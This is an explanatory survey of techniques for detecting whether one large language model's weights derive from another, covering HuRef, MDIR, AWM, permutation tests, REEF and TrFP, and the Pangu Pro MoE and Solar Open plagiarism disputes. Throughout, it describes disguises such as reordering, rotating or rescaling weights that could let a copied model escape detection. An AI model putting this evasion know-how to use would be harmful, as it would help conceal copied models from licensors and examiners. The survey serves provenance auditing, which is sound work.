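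Singular values measure how much a matrix stretches space, but not in which directions. Two large matrices of independent random numbers, drawn at the same scale, have a cosine similarity near 0 but almost identical singular values, which follow a curve called the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. An examiner therefore can't use singular values to distinguish one random initialization from another. The values become distinctive only as training moves them away from that curve, and two developers who use similar designs and settings may produce similar changes.

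GhostSpec gave OPT-6.7B a score of 0.5025 against Llama 2, although Meta trained the two models separately. By GhostSpec's formula, a pair whose difference equals the chosen cut-off scores exactly 0.5, so the score wrongly placed OPT-6.7B just on the related side. Qwen2.5-7B, also unrelated to Llama 2, scored 0.

HuRef does not depend on the choice of coordinates, but it keeps a number for every pair of named tokens, so it preserves information about directions that singular values lose. This probably explains why unrelated pairs of models scored so close to 0. However, HuRef works only if the two models have enough tokens in common and their embeddings have not changed too much.

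### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

In July 2025, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) used the simplest of these fingerprints to make the most public accusation, claiming in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE was derived from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They suspected upcycling, in which a developer copies an ordinary model's weights into a mixture-of-experts model and continues training. Huawei had presented Pangu Pro MoE as its own model, trained on 13 trillion tokens.

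The method computes the standard deviation of the numbers in each query, key, value and output matrix, which gives four curves across a model's layers. It rescales each curve to have mean 0 and variance 1, then measures its correlation with the matching curve from another model.

Reordering a matrix doesn't change its standard deviation, because the matrix contains the same numbers. A rotation preserves the sum of their squares, so the standard deviation hardly changes when their mean is near 0. Yoon and colleagues also call the method robust to linear projection, but that claim is too strong. Doubling the value matrix in one layer and halving the output matrix in the same layer changes both curves without affecting the model's output. Rescaling a whole curve doesn't correct for this, because it removes only a factor that all the layers share. This weakness could let a disguised copy escape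 detection, but it doesn't make a false accusation more likely.

The correlations between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 0.927 (0.867 for queries, 0.928 for keys, 0.939 for values and 0.973 for outputs). Most other pairs among the twelve models compared had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also had similar statistics in their feed-forward matrices. To check the method, Yoon and colleagues examined Qwen1.5-MoE, which Alibaba openly upcycled from a smaller model, and found that it still resembled its parent.

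Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation that month, stating that Pangu Pro MoE was not based on further training of another company's model and that its developers had followed the licences of the open-source code they used.

The correlation is striking, but the fingerprint contains little information. Qwen2.5-14B has 48 layers, so the four curves reduce about 14 billion weights to 192 numbers. Neighbouring layers tend to have similar values, so those numbers are not independent evidence. Correlations within the Qwen family reached 0.9, close to the Pangu figure of 0.927, and Yoon and colleagues attribute that range to natural variation among models that share training methods. If shared methods can produce 0.9, unusually similar methods might produce 0.927. Twelve models give only 66 pairs, too few to show how often that happens.

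Zhang and Goldstein later tested the standard-deviation method on LeaFBench, a benchmark of models with known parentage. A related pair scored higher than an unrelated one 99.5% of the time, compared with 99.4% for HuRef and 89.6% for REEF. When the cut-off was set so that 1% of unrelated pairs were wrongly flagged as related, the method identified 99.2% of related pairs and HuRef identified 94.3%. But Zhang and Goldstein note that no model in the benchmark has changes inside its attention heads, so these results don't test the method's known weakness. Zeng and colleagues warn that using standard deviations may risk false positives.

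The high correlation justified investigating Pangu, and descent from Qwen could plausibly explain it, but the correlation does not prove that Huawei copied the weights. Because both companies published their models, an examiner can look beyond the 192 summary numbers for agreement between individual rows and columns, which a shared recipe is unlikely to produce.

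## Matching two models before comparing them

Individual rows and columns hold far more evidence than summary numbers, but to compare them an examiner has to know which row of one model corresponds to which row of the other. Thakur and Khoury broke this correspondence by shuffling the hidden units in chat and instruction-tuned versions of four public models with 7 or 8 billion weights, which lowered the cosine similarity to the parent by 0.93 to 0.99.

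Matching means finding how the parts of one model correspond to the parts of the other and undoing the rearrangement, so that an ordinary comparison works again. It keeps information that some invariants discard, such as directions, which singular values don't record. But because matching searches for the rearrangement that makes two models most alike, it makes unrelated models look more alike too. Each method therefore needs a way to judge whether its match is better than chance.

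### Recovering a rotation from the embeddings

MDIR, the method of Zhang and Goldstein, uses tokens as fixed reference points, as HuRef does. The examiner takes the tokens that both vocabularies contain and puts their embeddings, in the same order, in the rows of two matrices, E for the reference model and E′ for the suspect. If the developer rotated the stream by R, then

E′ = ERᵀ + N

where N is whatever further training added. The learned gains don't complicate this step, since absorbing them changes only the matrices that come after a norm.

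The examiner then looks for the orthogonal matrix X that brings EXᵀ closest to E′, measured by the sum of squared differences. The polar decomposition gives the answer. It writes an invertible matrix as the product of an orthogonal matrix and a symmetric matrix that only stretches, and there is only one way to do this. Without further training,

E′ᵀE = R(EᵀE)

Here EᵀE is a pure stretch, so the orthogonal factor is R itself. After further training, it is an estimate of R, written R̂. To compute R̂, the examiner writes E′ᵀE as AΣBᵀ and replaces every singular value with 1, which gives R̂ = ABᵀ. The estimate is unique only if the models share at least as many tokens as the stream has dimensions.

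Any two models yield an R̂, whether or not they are related. For an undisguised descendant, R̂ should be close to the identity matrix, and for a reordered one, close to a permutation matrix. For unrelated models, it should look like a random orthogonal matrix, with no large entries. To distinguish these cases, MDIR picks one entry from each row and column of R̂ so that their sum is as large as possible. This is the assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves in about n³ steps, without trying all n! orders. Putting the coordinates in the matching order moves the chosen entries onto the diagonal, so their sum is the trace of the reordered matrix. For an exact copy, the trace is n, even if the copy's coordinates were reordered.

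### How large the trace has to be

Suppose R̂ is an n × n orthogonal matrix drawn uniformly at random. For any one order fixed in advance, the sum of the chosen entries behaves much like a standard normal variable, so it rarely exceeds 3. The probability that it exceeds c is roughly e^(−c²/2). MDIR, however, uses the best of n! orders, so Zhang and Goldstein multiply this probability by n!. In natural logarithms, the result is

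log p ≤ log n! − c²/2

where p is the probability that two unrelated models would produce a trace of at least c. They prove that R̂ is uniformly random if one model's embeddings are independent normal random numbers, as at initialization. For trained embeddings this is an approximation. They also derive the exponent in the limit of large n and leave out a constant factor, which could matter for a trace near the threshold but not for one far above it.

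Zhang and Goldstein tested the method on a modified version of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has a stream of 896 dimensions. They discarded the model's original embeddings, switched to a different tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), set the new embeddings to zero and trained the whole model on 12.05 billion tokens.

| Tokens of further training | Trace | Coordinates matched correctly | Bound on p |
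|---|---|---|---|
| 1.64 billion | 94.5 | 110 of 896 | not significant |
| 3.28 billion | 179.6 | 828 of 896 | 10^−4,750 |
| 4.82 billion | 254.6 | 896 of 896 | 10^−11,813 |
| 12.05 billion | 325.9 | 896 of 896 | 10^−20,806 |

For n = 896, log n! is about 5,199. The bound is informative only if c²/2 is larger than that, so c has to exceed √10,398, or about 102. At the first checkpoint, c²/2 was 4,465, so the upper bound on log p was 5,199 − 4,465 = 734, which is useless because log p can never exceed 0. At the last checkpoint, the trace was still only 36% of its maximum, but c²/2 was about 53,105, so log p was at most −47,906. Dividing by 2.303 to convert to powers of ten gives an upper bound on p of about 10^−20,800.

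A threshold as high as 102 is reasonable. By a rough estimate, the largest entries from each of the 896 rows of a random orthogonal matrix add up to about 96, so two unrelated models could come close to 94.5.

Even so, MDIR's bound treats all orders alike, so it leaves out strong evidence in the first checkpoint. The best order already put 110 coordinates in their original positions. A random order leaves one coordinate in place on average, and the probability that it leaves 110 or more in place is below 1/110!, or about 10^−178. If nobody has reordered the suspect, an examiner can use this evidence. The exact permutation test of Zhu and colleagues relies on the same idea.

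The new embeddings started at zero, so the match cannot have come from the old ones. It probably returned because the inherited layers still read the stream in the old coordinates, and the new embeddings had to fit those coordinates. Changing the tokenizer therefore hid this model's lineage from MDIR only briefly.

Random noise was no better as a disguise. Zhang and Goldstein added noise as large as the weights to the embeddings of two models. Both models fell to 26–27% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where guessing scores 25%, but their traces stayed above 99% of the maximum. The product E′ᵀE sums over every shared token, so most of the noise averages out.

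On the LeaFBench benchmark, MDIR separated all related pairs from all unrelated ones, and any cut-off for p between 10^−3 and 10^−125,105 gave the same result. Probabilities this small depend entirely on the assumption that R̂ is uniformly random for unrelated models, which nobody can check that far into the tail of the distribution.

### Rotations that mix coordinates

After a general rotation of the stream, R̂ can estimate R accurately and still have a low trace, because R itself has no large entries. The embeddings alone then aren't enough to distinguish a disguised copy from an unrelated model, so MDIR uses R̂ to undo the rotation in the rest of the model and repeats the test on the attention matrices, where a copy should again produce something close to a permutation.

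Zhu and colleagues tried a similar repair, looking for the rotation that best fitted a weight matrix of one model to the corresponding matrix of the other. They found it unreliable because the fitted rotation also aligned independent models. This isn't surprising, since such a rotation has millions of adjustable numbers. An examiner can reduce the problem by fitting the rotation on one part of the model and testing it on another, as MDIR does with embeddings and then attention.

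Some risk remains because separately trained models use similar words in similar ways, and a rotation fitted to their embeddings might carry some of that similarity into later layers. In one reassuring experiment, Zhang and Goldstein trained four models of 291 million weights, combining two random initializations with two datasets. Models with the same initialization matched clearly even when trained on different data. Models with different initializations did not match significantly even when trained on the same data, although their attention matrices shared some patterns. Four small models are too few to rule out the risk, so an examiner who relies on a fitted rotation should run the same procedure on pairs of large models known to be unrelated.

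*Who Built This Model?* (2026), a later paper on tracing models, counts shared data, shared initialization, and shared optimization as forms of lineage. The four-model experiment suggests that MDIR detects only shared initialization.

Changes inside the attention heads also make matching harder. MDIR compares value matrices directly, and Zhang and Goldstein do not guarantee that it can recover a general invertible matrix applied between the value and output matrices. An examiner can address this by combining the two approaches. Any such matrix cancels in the product W_O W_V, so once R̂ has undone the rotation of the stream, the examiner can compare the two models' products entry by entry, without reducing them to singular values.

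### Matching coordinates, then comparing attention

AWM, the method of Zeng and colleagues, assumes that a developer has only rescaled, reordered or sign-flipped the coordinates of the stream. This makes the search simpler:

1. For the shared tokens, compute the cosine similarity between every column of one embedding matrix and every column of the other. Each column holds one coordinate's values across all those tokens.
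2. Solve the assignment problem on the absolute similarities, since a flipped coordinate gives a value near −1. The solution gives the order, and the signs identify the flipped coordinates.
3. Apply that order and those signs to the query and key matrices in every layer.
4. Compare the matrices by unbiased centered kernel alignment and average the absolute scores over all layers.

Kernel alignment compares two models without matching anything inside their heads. Let X be a model's transposed query matrix, with one row for each coordinate of the residual stream. For each model, the method computes XXᵀ, a table of the dot products between every pair of rows, and then measures how well the two tables agree. If a developer rotates the internal coordinates of the heads by an orthogonal matrix U, X becomes XU, but the table stays the same because XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.

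The ordinary version of kernel alignment overstates the similarity of unrelated matrices. A row's dot product with itself is large in any matrix, so even unrelated tables of dot products agree along the diagonal. A short calculation gives a score of about 0.5 for two unrelated square matrices of random numbers. The unbiased version sets the diagonal to zero and corrects for the remaining bias, which brings their expected score close to 0. With the unbiased version, fine-tuned models in Zeng and colleagues' tests scored on average 356 standard deviations from the mean of unrelated pairs, compared with 18 for the ordinary version.

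Zeng and colleagues report that the whole computation takes less than 30 seconds on one NVIDIA 3090, a consumer graphics card. At that speed, an examiner could compare a suspect model with a thousand public models in under eight and a half hours. AWM also works with only about 100 shared tokens, because it needs only enough to tell the columns apart.

The test set had 60 related pairs, some separated by very long further training, and 90 unrelated pairs. Every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair, and no unrelated pair scored above 1.5 on a scale of 100. This is a good result, but 90 unrelated pairs would be too few to rule out a false positive rate of 3% even if they were independent, and they are not fully independent because they come from only 20 models.

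Zeng and colleagues also altered five models in the ways their theorems allow, and AWM scored 100% each time. Two changes outside those theorems could still cause problems. An uneven stretch of query and key coordinates alters XXᵀ, which would lower the alignment score. An examiner could address this by comparing the product W_Qᵀ W_K instead of the separate matrices. After a general rotation of the stream, no reordering of columns is correct, so the assignment step fails. An examiner could use MDIR's R̂ in its place. AWM's published error rates would not apply to a test with these modifications.

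### Two matchings that should agree

Zhu and colleagues designed a test that runs the same text through both models and compares what the hidden units compute. It works without recovering the rotation, because a rotation of the stream cancels before it reaches the hidden units, leaving Gx and Ux unchanged.

The test matches the hidden units of two feed-forward blocks twice, once using only the gate activations Gx and once using only the up-projection activations Ux. Each time, it records each unit's activations over many tokens, computes the cosine similarity of every pair of units and solves the assignment problem. It then measures how well the two matchings agree, using Spearman's rank correlation, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to behave like a p-value. Finally, it combines the numbers from all the blocks into one result for the model.

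The two-unit block from earlier shows why this works. The inputs (2, 1) and (1, 2) give these activations:

| | Gate activations | Up-projection activations |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unit 1 | (3, 3) | (2, 1) |
| Original, unit 2 | (1, −1) | (4, 5) |
| Altered, unit 1 | (1, −1) | (4, 5) |
| Altered, unit 2 | (3, 3) | (20, 10) |

The gate activations match original unit 1 with altered unit 2, and original unit 2 with altered unit 1. The up-projection activations give the same pairs, because cosine similarity is unaffected by the factor of 10. Such agreement would happen by chance half the time with two units, but close agreement by chance is practically impossible with 11,008.

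A developer who reorders the units changes both matchings in the same way, so they still agree. To break the agreement, the developer would have to reorder the rows of G without reordering the rows of U to match, and Zhu and colleagues conjecture that in general this can't be done without changing the output. But cosine similarity depends on sign, and a developer can flip the sign of a row of U without changing the output by also flipping its column of D. So an examiner should match the up-projection activations on absolute values, as AWM does for coordinates.

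### How the robust test performed

Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that share the Llama 7B architecture, which gave 69 related pairs and 141 independent ones. The p-value was at most 2.2×10^−308 for every related pair, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent at full precision. The p-values for the independent pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when models are independent.

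They also disguised Llama 2 7B and two of its fine-tunes by rotating the stream, replacing the gains and making several other changes. The three HuRef terms fell to between 0.03 and 0.16, no higher than for some independent models, while the robust test still gave results below 10^−307. HuRef should still work if the examiner absorbs the gains first, a step the robust test did not need.

In a harder test, they replaced the feed-forward blocks of Vicuna 7B, a fine-tune of Llama 2, one at a time. Each new block had twice as many hidden units and started from random weights. They trained it for 10,000 steps to reproduce the old block's outputs on random inputs, then compared it with the corresponding block of Llama 2. For 31 of the 32 blocks, the result was between 10^−174 and 10^−614. For block 31, it was about 10^−26, and the new block had also failed to imitate the old one closely.

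These new blocks evidently learned hidden units much like the old ones, which makes the test hard to evade. But each new block began from its own random weights, so a low value can't distinguish a copied block from one that somebody trained to imitate the original. Either way, the developer needed the original's weights, since an online service does not reveal the outputs of individual blocks.

Zhu and colleagues use the same effect to extend the test to models without gated blocks. For each model, they train a gated block to imitate one of the model's own blocks, then compare the two imitations. The test gave 3×10^−61 for GPT-2 and one of its fine-tunes, and between 0.36 and 0.77 for three independent pairs.

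The robust test has no exact guarantee. It relies on the conjecture about G and U, and on the even spread of its p-values across the 141 independent pairs. Those pairs come from only six model families, which can be combined in 15 ways, so many are near-repeats. They can show that the test rarely gives a p-value as low as 0.01 for independent models, but they can't confirm that a p-value of 10^−300 is accurate.

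Another check used two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues trained on the same data from different random weights. The p-values were 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.03 after 18 billion. The 0.03 is not alarming alone, since at least one of four p-values would be that low by chance about a tenth of the time. But the p-values fell from each checkpoint to the next, and it would be useful to know whether they would have kept falling in a full-length run.

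### Tracing individual layers

Matching can also show which parts of one model came from which parts of another. Meta reported that it made Llama 3.2 3B and 1B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 blocks. Zhu and colleagues ran the robust test on every pairing of a 3B block with an 8B block and counted values below 10^−4 as matches. All 28 blocks of the 3B model matched a block of the 8B model, in order. The unmatched 8B blocks were 11, 17, 23 and 29, so Meta seems to have removed every sixth block from block 11 onwards. If the values behave like p-values, the 896 comparisons would produce about 0.09 false matches on average.

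The hidden units showed a similar pattern. Pruning had reduced them from 14,336 to 8,192 per block, and in the first block the remaining units appeared to come from across the original 14,336 positions, not just the first 8,192.

For the 1B model, the robust test found 13 of the 16 blocks. MDIR, which compared value matrices instead of feed-forward activations, placed all 16 and agreed with the robust test on those 13. Because the two methods use different weights, their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone. AWM's score was also weakest for this model, at 12 standard deviations from the mean of unrelated pairs, compared with more than 100 for each of the other 59 descendants. Heavy pruning evidently weakens all three kinds of match, though all three methods still detected the relationship.

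### What a match leaves open

All three methods need the weights of a particular reference model. If a developer started from an unpublished model, the suspect model may not match any available one. Finding no match among all public models is therefore only weak evidence that training began from random weights, especially as MDIR may miss some combinations of changes.

A successful match doesn't show which model came first. Zhu and colleagues' test can't distinguish a parent and its fine-tune from two fine-tunes of a common ancestor, and Zhang and Goldstein report the same kind of limitation for MDIR. If two companies each accuse the other of copying, a match shows that their models share weights, but the examiner needs other evidence, such as dated copies from the training runs, to decide who copied whom.

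## Deciding whether a similarity is evidence or coincidence

Before treating a match as evidence, an examiner has to know how similar two independent models would be anyway. In the TokenPrint comparison, for example, models trained separately on the same data scored higher than fine-tunes of a common base. Statisticians deal with this by stating a null hypothesis, the innocent explanation, and computing a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much similarity if that explanation is true.

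Zhu and colleagues test lineage against the null hypothesis that two models' weights are statistically independent. This hypothesis holds for any two models whose starting weights were drawn separately, because Zhu and colleagues treat everything else, including the data, batch order and optimizer, as a fixed procedure applied to the starting weights. Shared data or methods therefore can't explain a tiny p-value from a valid test.

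### Shuffled copies as a control group

The obvious way to measure coincidence would be to retrain one of the models many times from new random weights and see how similar the results are to the other model. Nobody can afford that for a large model. Zhu and colleagues get a valid control group almost for free by reordering hidden units. To compare a reference model A with a suspect model B, the examiner takes these steps:

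1. Compute a similarity between A and B, such as the distance between their weights with the sign reversed.
2. Put A's hidden units in a random order, moving each unit's weights together so that A's output stays the same, and compute the similarity between this copy and B. Repeat this T times.
3. Count the copies that are at least as similar to B as the original A is, breaking ties at random. The p-value is (1 + count)/(T + 1).

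With 99 copies, if A in its original order is more similar to B than every shuffled copy, the p-value is 1/100.

This p-value is exact because of two facts about training. The program that draws the initial weights treats all hidden units alike, so any order of the same units was equally likely at the start. The usual optimizers also ignore a unit's position. If the units had started in a different order, training would have produced the same model with its units in that different order. In symbols, for a training procedure A, starting weights θ and reordering π,

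π(A(θ)) = A(π(θ))

The same training run was therefore equally likely to produce the original or any of the shuffled copies. If B is unrelated to the reference model, the original is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1 versions, so it comes first with probability 1/(T + 1).

The proof requires no assumptions about how B was made, so a licensor who knows how its own model was trained can rely on the p-value without trusting the suspect model's developer.

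### What breaks the guarantee

If a developer copies A and reorders the hidden units, A's original order no longer has any special relation to B. The p-value will usually be unremarkable, and the examiner will miss the copy. This failure can't lead to a false accusation, because the guarantee for innocent models still holds. Zhu and colleagues built the robust test to catch such copies.

False accusations could arise if the reference model's training treated units differently according to their position. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a learning rate that depends on a unit's index. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also breaks the simple version of the proof, but they extend the result to cover it and note that language models rarely use it now. The examiner also has to shuffle only interchangeable components. Query and key coordinates are not interchangeable,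 because rotary encoding rotates each pair of coordinates at its own speed.

Two models can also match because their developers used the same random seed. Software draws a model's initial weights from a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so two developers who use the same architecture, software and default seed could start from identical weights without either having seen the other's model. The test would correctly reject independence even though nobody had copied anything. An examiner who finds a match should therefore ask both developers for their seeds and initialization code.

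### From one block to a whole model

The number of shuffled copies limits how small a simulated p-value can get. To reach 10^−10, the examiner would need ten billion copies. Zhu and colleagues avoid this limit by using a statistic whose distribution under the null hypothesis is known in advance.

They match the hidden units of a block in A to those of the same block in B by cosine similarity, then check whether units tend to match the unit in the same position. If the models are independent, all h! possible matchings of h units are equally likely. Spearman's rank correlation measures how close the matching is to the original order:

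r = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / (h(h² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between the positions of unit i and its match. r is 1 if every unit matches its own position and close to 0 if the matching is random. With the 11,008 units of a Llama 2 7B block, even r = 0.03 has a p-value of about 0.0008. The conversion from r to a p-value uses a standard approximation, so the exponents of very small p-values are not exact.

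Fisher's method combines the p-values from all the blocks into one. For p-values p₁ to p_L from L independent tests, it computes −2Σ ln pᵢ, which follows a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. The blocks count as independent tests because the units in one block can be reordered without affecting any other block. A p-value of 0.1 is unremarkable for a single block, but if each of 32 blocks gave that value, the combined p-value would be about 2×10^−8.

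### Related models, unrelated models and near-twins

Zhu and colleagues ran the exact test on the same 210 pairs of Llama-architecture models as the robust test. Two versions, one comparing up-projection weights and the other comparing hidden activations, gave p-values of at most 2.2×10^−308 for all 69 related pairs. The table shows some of the results for Llama 2 7B.

| Compared with Llama 2 7B | Related? | p-value from weights | p-value from activations |
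|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | no | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Amber | no | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | no | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Code Llama 7B | yes | below 10^−307 | below 10^−307 |
| Llemma 7B | yes | below 10^−307 | below 10^−307 |

Comparing outputs would have misled an examiner here. Of Code Llama, LLaMA and Amber, only Code Llama descends from Llama 2, yet its next-token probabilities differ the most from Llama 2's.

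The plain distance between weights also works better in the permutation test than on its own. Earlier researchers had concluded that distance was unreliable because they found that related models are sometimes further apart than unrelated ones. When Zhu and colleagues compared each distance with the distances for shuffled copies of the same model, every related pair had a p-value of 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 copies. The shuffled copies probably correct for differences between models in the overall size of their weights.

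At a larger scale, the test rejected independence between Llama 2 70B and Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin, gave p-values of 0.57 and 0.54.

The hardest innocent case is a pair of models that differ only in their random choices, like the two OLMo models that Zhu and colleagues used to check the robust test. Those models had different initial weights and saw the same data in a different order. These are the p-values from three versions of the exact test:

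| Tokens of training | Weights matched | Activations matched | Distance between weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1 billion | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| 10 billion | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.93 |
| 18 billion | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

The smallest of the twelve is 0.06, about what chance alone would produce. The steady fall that the robust test showed on these models doesn't appear here. Eighteen billion tokens is a short training run, but the proof for the exact test also covers longer runs. The experiment mainly confirms that real training software meets the proof's assumptions.

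### The accusation against Solar Open

A dispute in South Korea in January 2026 shows what can happen when someone publishes a similarity without a control. Upstage, a Seoul company, had entered its model Solar Open 100B in a government programme to build national AI models. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry required entrants to train their models from scratch, and judged this by whether the weights were randomly initialized and the training record was complete.

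On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the rival company Sionic AI, claimed that Solar Open derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his evidence was a 96.8% similarity in parts of the models' LayerNorm parameters (their learned gains). In a post quoted by the newspaper, Ko called it "highly regrettable" that a suspected copy had entered a taxpayer-funded project.

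A cosine similarity of 0.968 between two lists of gains is close to meaningless, because gains typically start at 1 and stay positive, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, the lists (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 4/4.16, or about 0.96. Subtracting the mean of 1 from each list leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), whose correlation is 0, so the high score came entirely from the shared mean.

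For two long, unrelated lists with mean m and standard deviation s, the cosine similarity is about m²/(m² + s²). A standard deviation of 18% of the mean therefore gives 0.968. The permutation test would have exposed the problem within seconds. If the cosine stays near 0.968 after the examiner shuffles one model's gains, their original order contributes nothing to the similarity. INTELLECT-3, an acknowledged descendant of GLM-4.5-Air, would be a useful positive control. It should keep a high correlation with its parent after centring, and so should Solar Open if it were copied, unless somebody had reordered its coordinates.

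Upstage answered on 2 January with a public session in Seoul, where its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs, checkpoints and loss curves. He argued that gains are generally similar across transformers. The company also presented Pearson correlations, which subtract the mean, as evidence that the two models shared no pattern. Sung-bin Lim, a statistician at Korea University, also said that cosine similarity alone couldn't establish plagiarism.

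Upstage's defence included a figure, reported by KoreaTechDesk, that only 0.0004% of Solar Open's parameters matched those of GLM-4.5-Air. Of 100 billion parameters, that is 400,000, about as many as the normalization gains in a model of this size (48 layers with two norms of 4,096 gains each would have 393,216). The figure may therefore be the share of parameters that the accusers examined, rather than the share that matched. If it does count exact matches, it is weak evidence of independence, because further training or reordering would also remove exact matches from a copied model.

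Ko was also suspicious of Upstage's code. According to Digital Today, Kim said the company had used parts of an openly licensed Hugging Face codebase to make the model easier to run, and had since corrected the licence wording. Shared code of this kind is not evidence of where the weights came from.

*South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* (Yoo, 2026) reported on 6 January that the dispute had ended with a public apology and technical verification. The science minister spoke of a "bright future for Korean AI". The ministry had already said it would do an additional check of its own before the programme's evaluation in mid-January.

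The failed accusation doesn't by itself prove that Solar Open was independent. Copying the model and reordering the stream would also produce a low correlation between gains. An examiner would test for that by matching the models' embeddings or hidden units. What Upstage's training logs can prove is a separate question.

### Why activations look alike

Comparing what two models compute, instead of their weights, avoids many disguises but adds a new source of coincidence, because both models process the same text. REEF, from the paper by Zhang and colleagues that tested HuRef, runs 200 question-and-answer texts through both models and compares their activations at one layer, usually the eighteenth.

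REEF applies to activations the kernel alignment that AWM uses on weights. Let X hold one model's activations, with one row per text, and Y the other's. With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the formula is

score = tr(KHLH) / √(tr(KHKH) · tr(LHLH))

The matrix H subtracts averages, and tr sums the diagonal of a matrix. The score is high if both models treat the same pairs of texts as similar. As in AWM, rotations don't affect the score, and the two models can have streams of different widths.

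In Zhang and colleagues' tests of REEF, models derived from Llama 2 7B had a similarity score of 0.9973 with it at layer 18, while unrelated models scored 0.2223. Llemma still scored 0.9962, although it was retrained so heavily that HuRef fails to detect its origin. On these figures, REEF looks like a better test than HuRef.

In *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found two problems. To demonstrate the first, they generated two unrelated sets of random numbers, each representing 200 texts and 8,192 coordinates. Kernel alignment gave the two sets a similarity score of 0.976. The high score comes from the diagonal bias that AWM corrects, which is worse here because there are far more coordinates than texts. A short calculation puts the expected score near d/(d + n) for d coordinates and n texts, so lowering it to 0.1 would take about 74,000 texts.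 The unbiased version of kernel alignment gave the same data a score of 0.001.

The second problem remains after the bias is corrected. Tang and colleagues compared seven trained models, none derived from another, including Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. Even with the unbiased version, every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. REEF's customary cut-off of 0.5 would classify every pair as related.

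They then replaced the weights of all seven models with random ones and repeated the measurement. Most pairs now scored between 0.31 and 0.54, and the average was 0.46. So similar architectures and identical inputs produce a good part of the similarity, and training adds more. It makes sense that training adds some, because any competent model should represent two questions about the same subject as more alike than two questions about different ones.

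The scores of related and unrelated pairs can overlap. Qwen3-1.7B's base version scored 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 against Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues count as unrelated. Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 both come from Alibaba and may share training data, so it is especially important that a lineage test not classify pairs like this as related.

Zhang and colleagues found scores near 0.22 for unrelated models, while Tang and colleagues, using the same number of texts and the same layer, found an average of 0.72 with the uncorrected formula. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the two teams tested different models and may also have extracted the activations differently. An examiner shouldn't borrow a cut-off from either paper without running known unrelated pairs through the same software.

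Some of REEF's apparent successes now look doubtful. Zhang and colleagues reported that it had identified OpenLLaMA and MPT as two further sources of FuseLLM, with scores of 0.67 and 0.62, but Tang and colleagues found similar scores between unrelated models. The three scores reported for another merged model, FuseChat, also match those for three pruned versions of Llama 2 to four decimal places, so one set is probably a copying error.

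When Tang and colleagues correctly reordered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, HuRef's score stayed at 1.0000. This result does support HuRef, and it is further evidence that the collapse reported in the REEF experiment came from a faulty reordering.

### Comparing how activations change

Tang and colleagues propose an alternative called TrFP, which measures how the residual stream changes from layer to layer. Write h(l) for the stream at the last token after l layers. For each text and layer, TrFP records three numbers:

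- the size of the layer's update relative to its input, ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖
- the change in that ratio since the previous layer
- the total distance from the starting point, ‖h(l+1) − h(0)‖

All three depend only on lengths, so reordering or rotating the stream does not change them. TrFP then subtracts each number's average over the texts at that layer. This removes a component that unrelated models may share, as centring the gains did in the Solar Open case. TrFP then divides by an overall scale, pairs layers by relative depth and averages the cosine similarities of the resulting triples.

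The main test used 56 models from seven families, giving 98 related and 672 unrelated pairs, with a cut-off of 0.5 for every method. TrFP classified every pair correctly. HuRef classified every unrelated pair correctly but missed 6.1% of the related ones. REEF classified every pair as related. A higher cut-off would have helped REEF, so its result is more a sign that the customary cut-off is wrong than that the method is useless.

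TrFP's perfect score on 672 pairs is less conclusive than it looks, because the pairs come from only seven families, which can be combined in 21 ways. If each combination counts once, seeing no errors is still consistent with a false positive rate of 13%. Unrelated pairs also had an average similarity of 0.248 under TrFP, so some shared behaviour remains after centring. Under HuRef, their average was 0.003.

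TrFP seems strongest on heavily retrained models. It gave Llemma a score of 0.9995 against Llama 2, whereas HuRef gave the same pair 0.016. Oddly, TrFP's average for all related pairs in the main test was only 0.887, though many of those models were much less altered. All six models in the fine-tuning experiment descend from Llama 2, so the near-perfect scores may partly reflect something peculiar to that model.

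The examiner should keep the test texts private. When Tang and colleagues trained two models to lower their TrFP scores, the scores fell towards −1 on the texts used for that training but stayed above 0.5 on other texts.

### The same benchmark for every method

Papers use such different cut-offs and model collections that comparing their results requires a common test. *SoK* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LeaFBench for this purpose. It contains 149 versions of seven base models, produced by methods such as fine-tuning, quantization and merging, or by changes in use such as a different system prompt. Testing 13 possible source models against all 149 versions gives 1,937 pairs.

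In the table, AUC is the probability that a random related pair scores higher than a random unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Method | Compares | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | weights | 0.995 | 99.2% |
| HuRef | weights | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| REEF | activations | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| Gradient statistics | gradients | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| Four output-based methods | responses | 0.581–0.712 | 22.7–35.6% |

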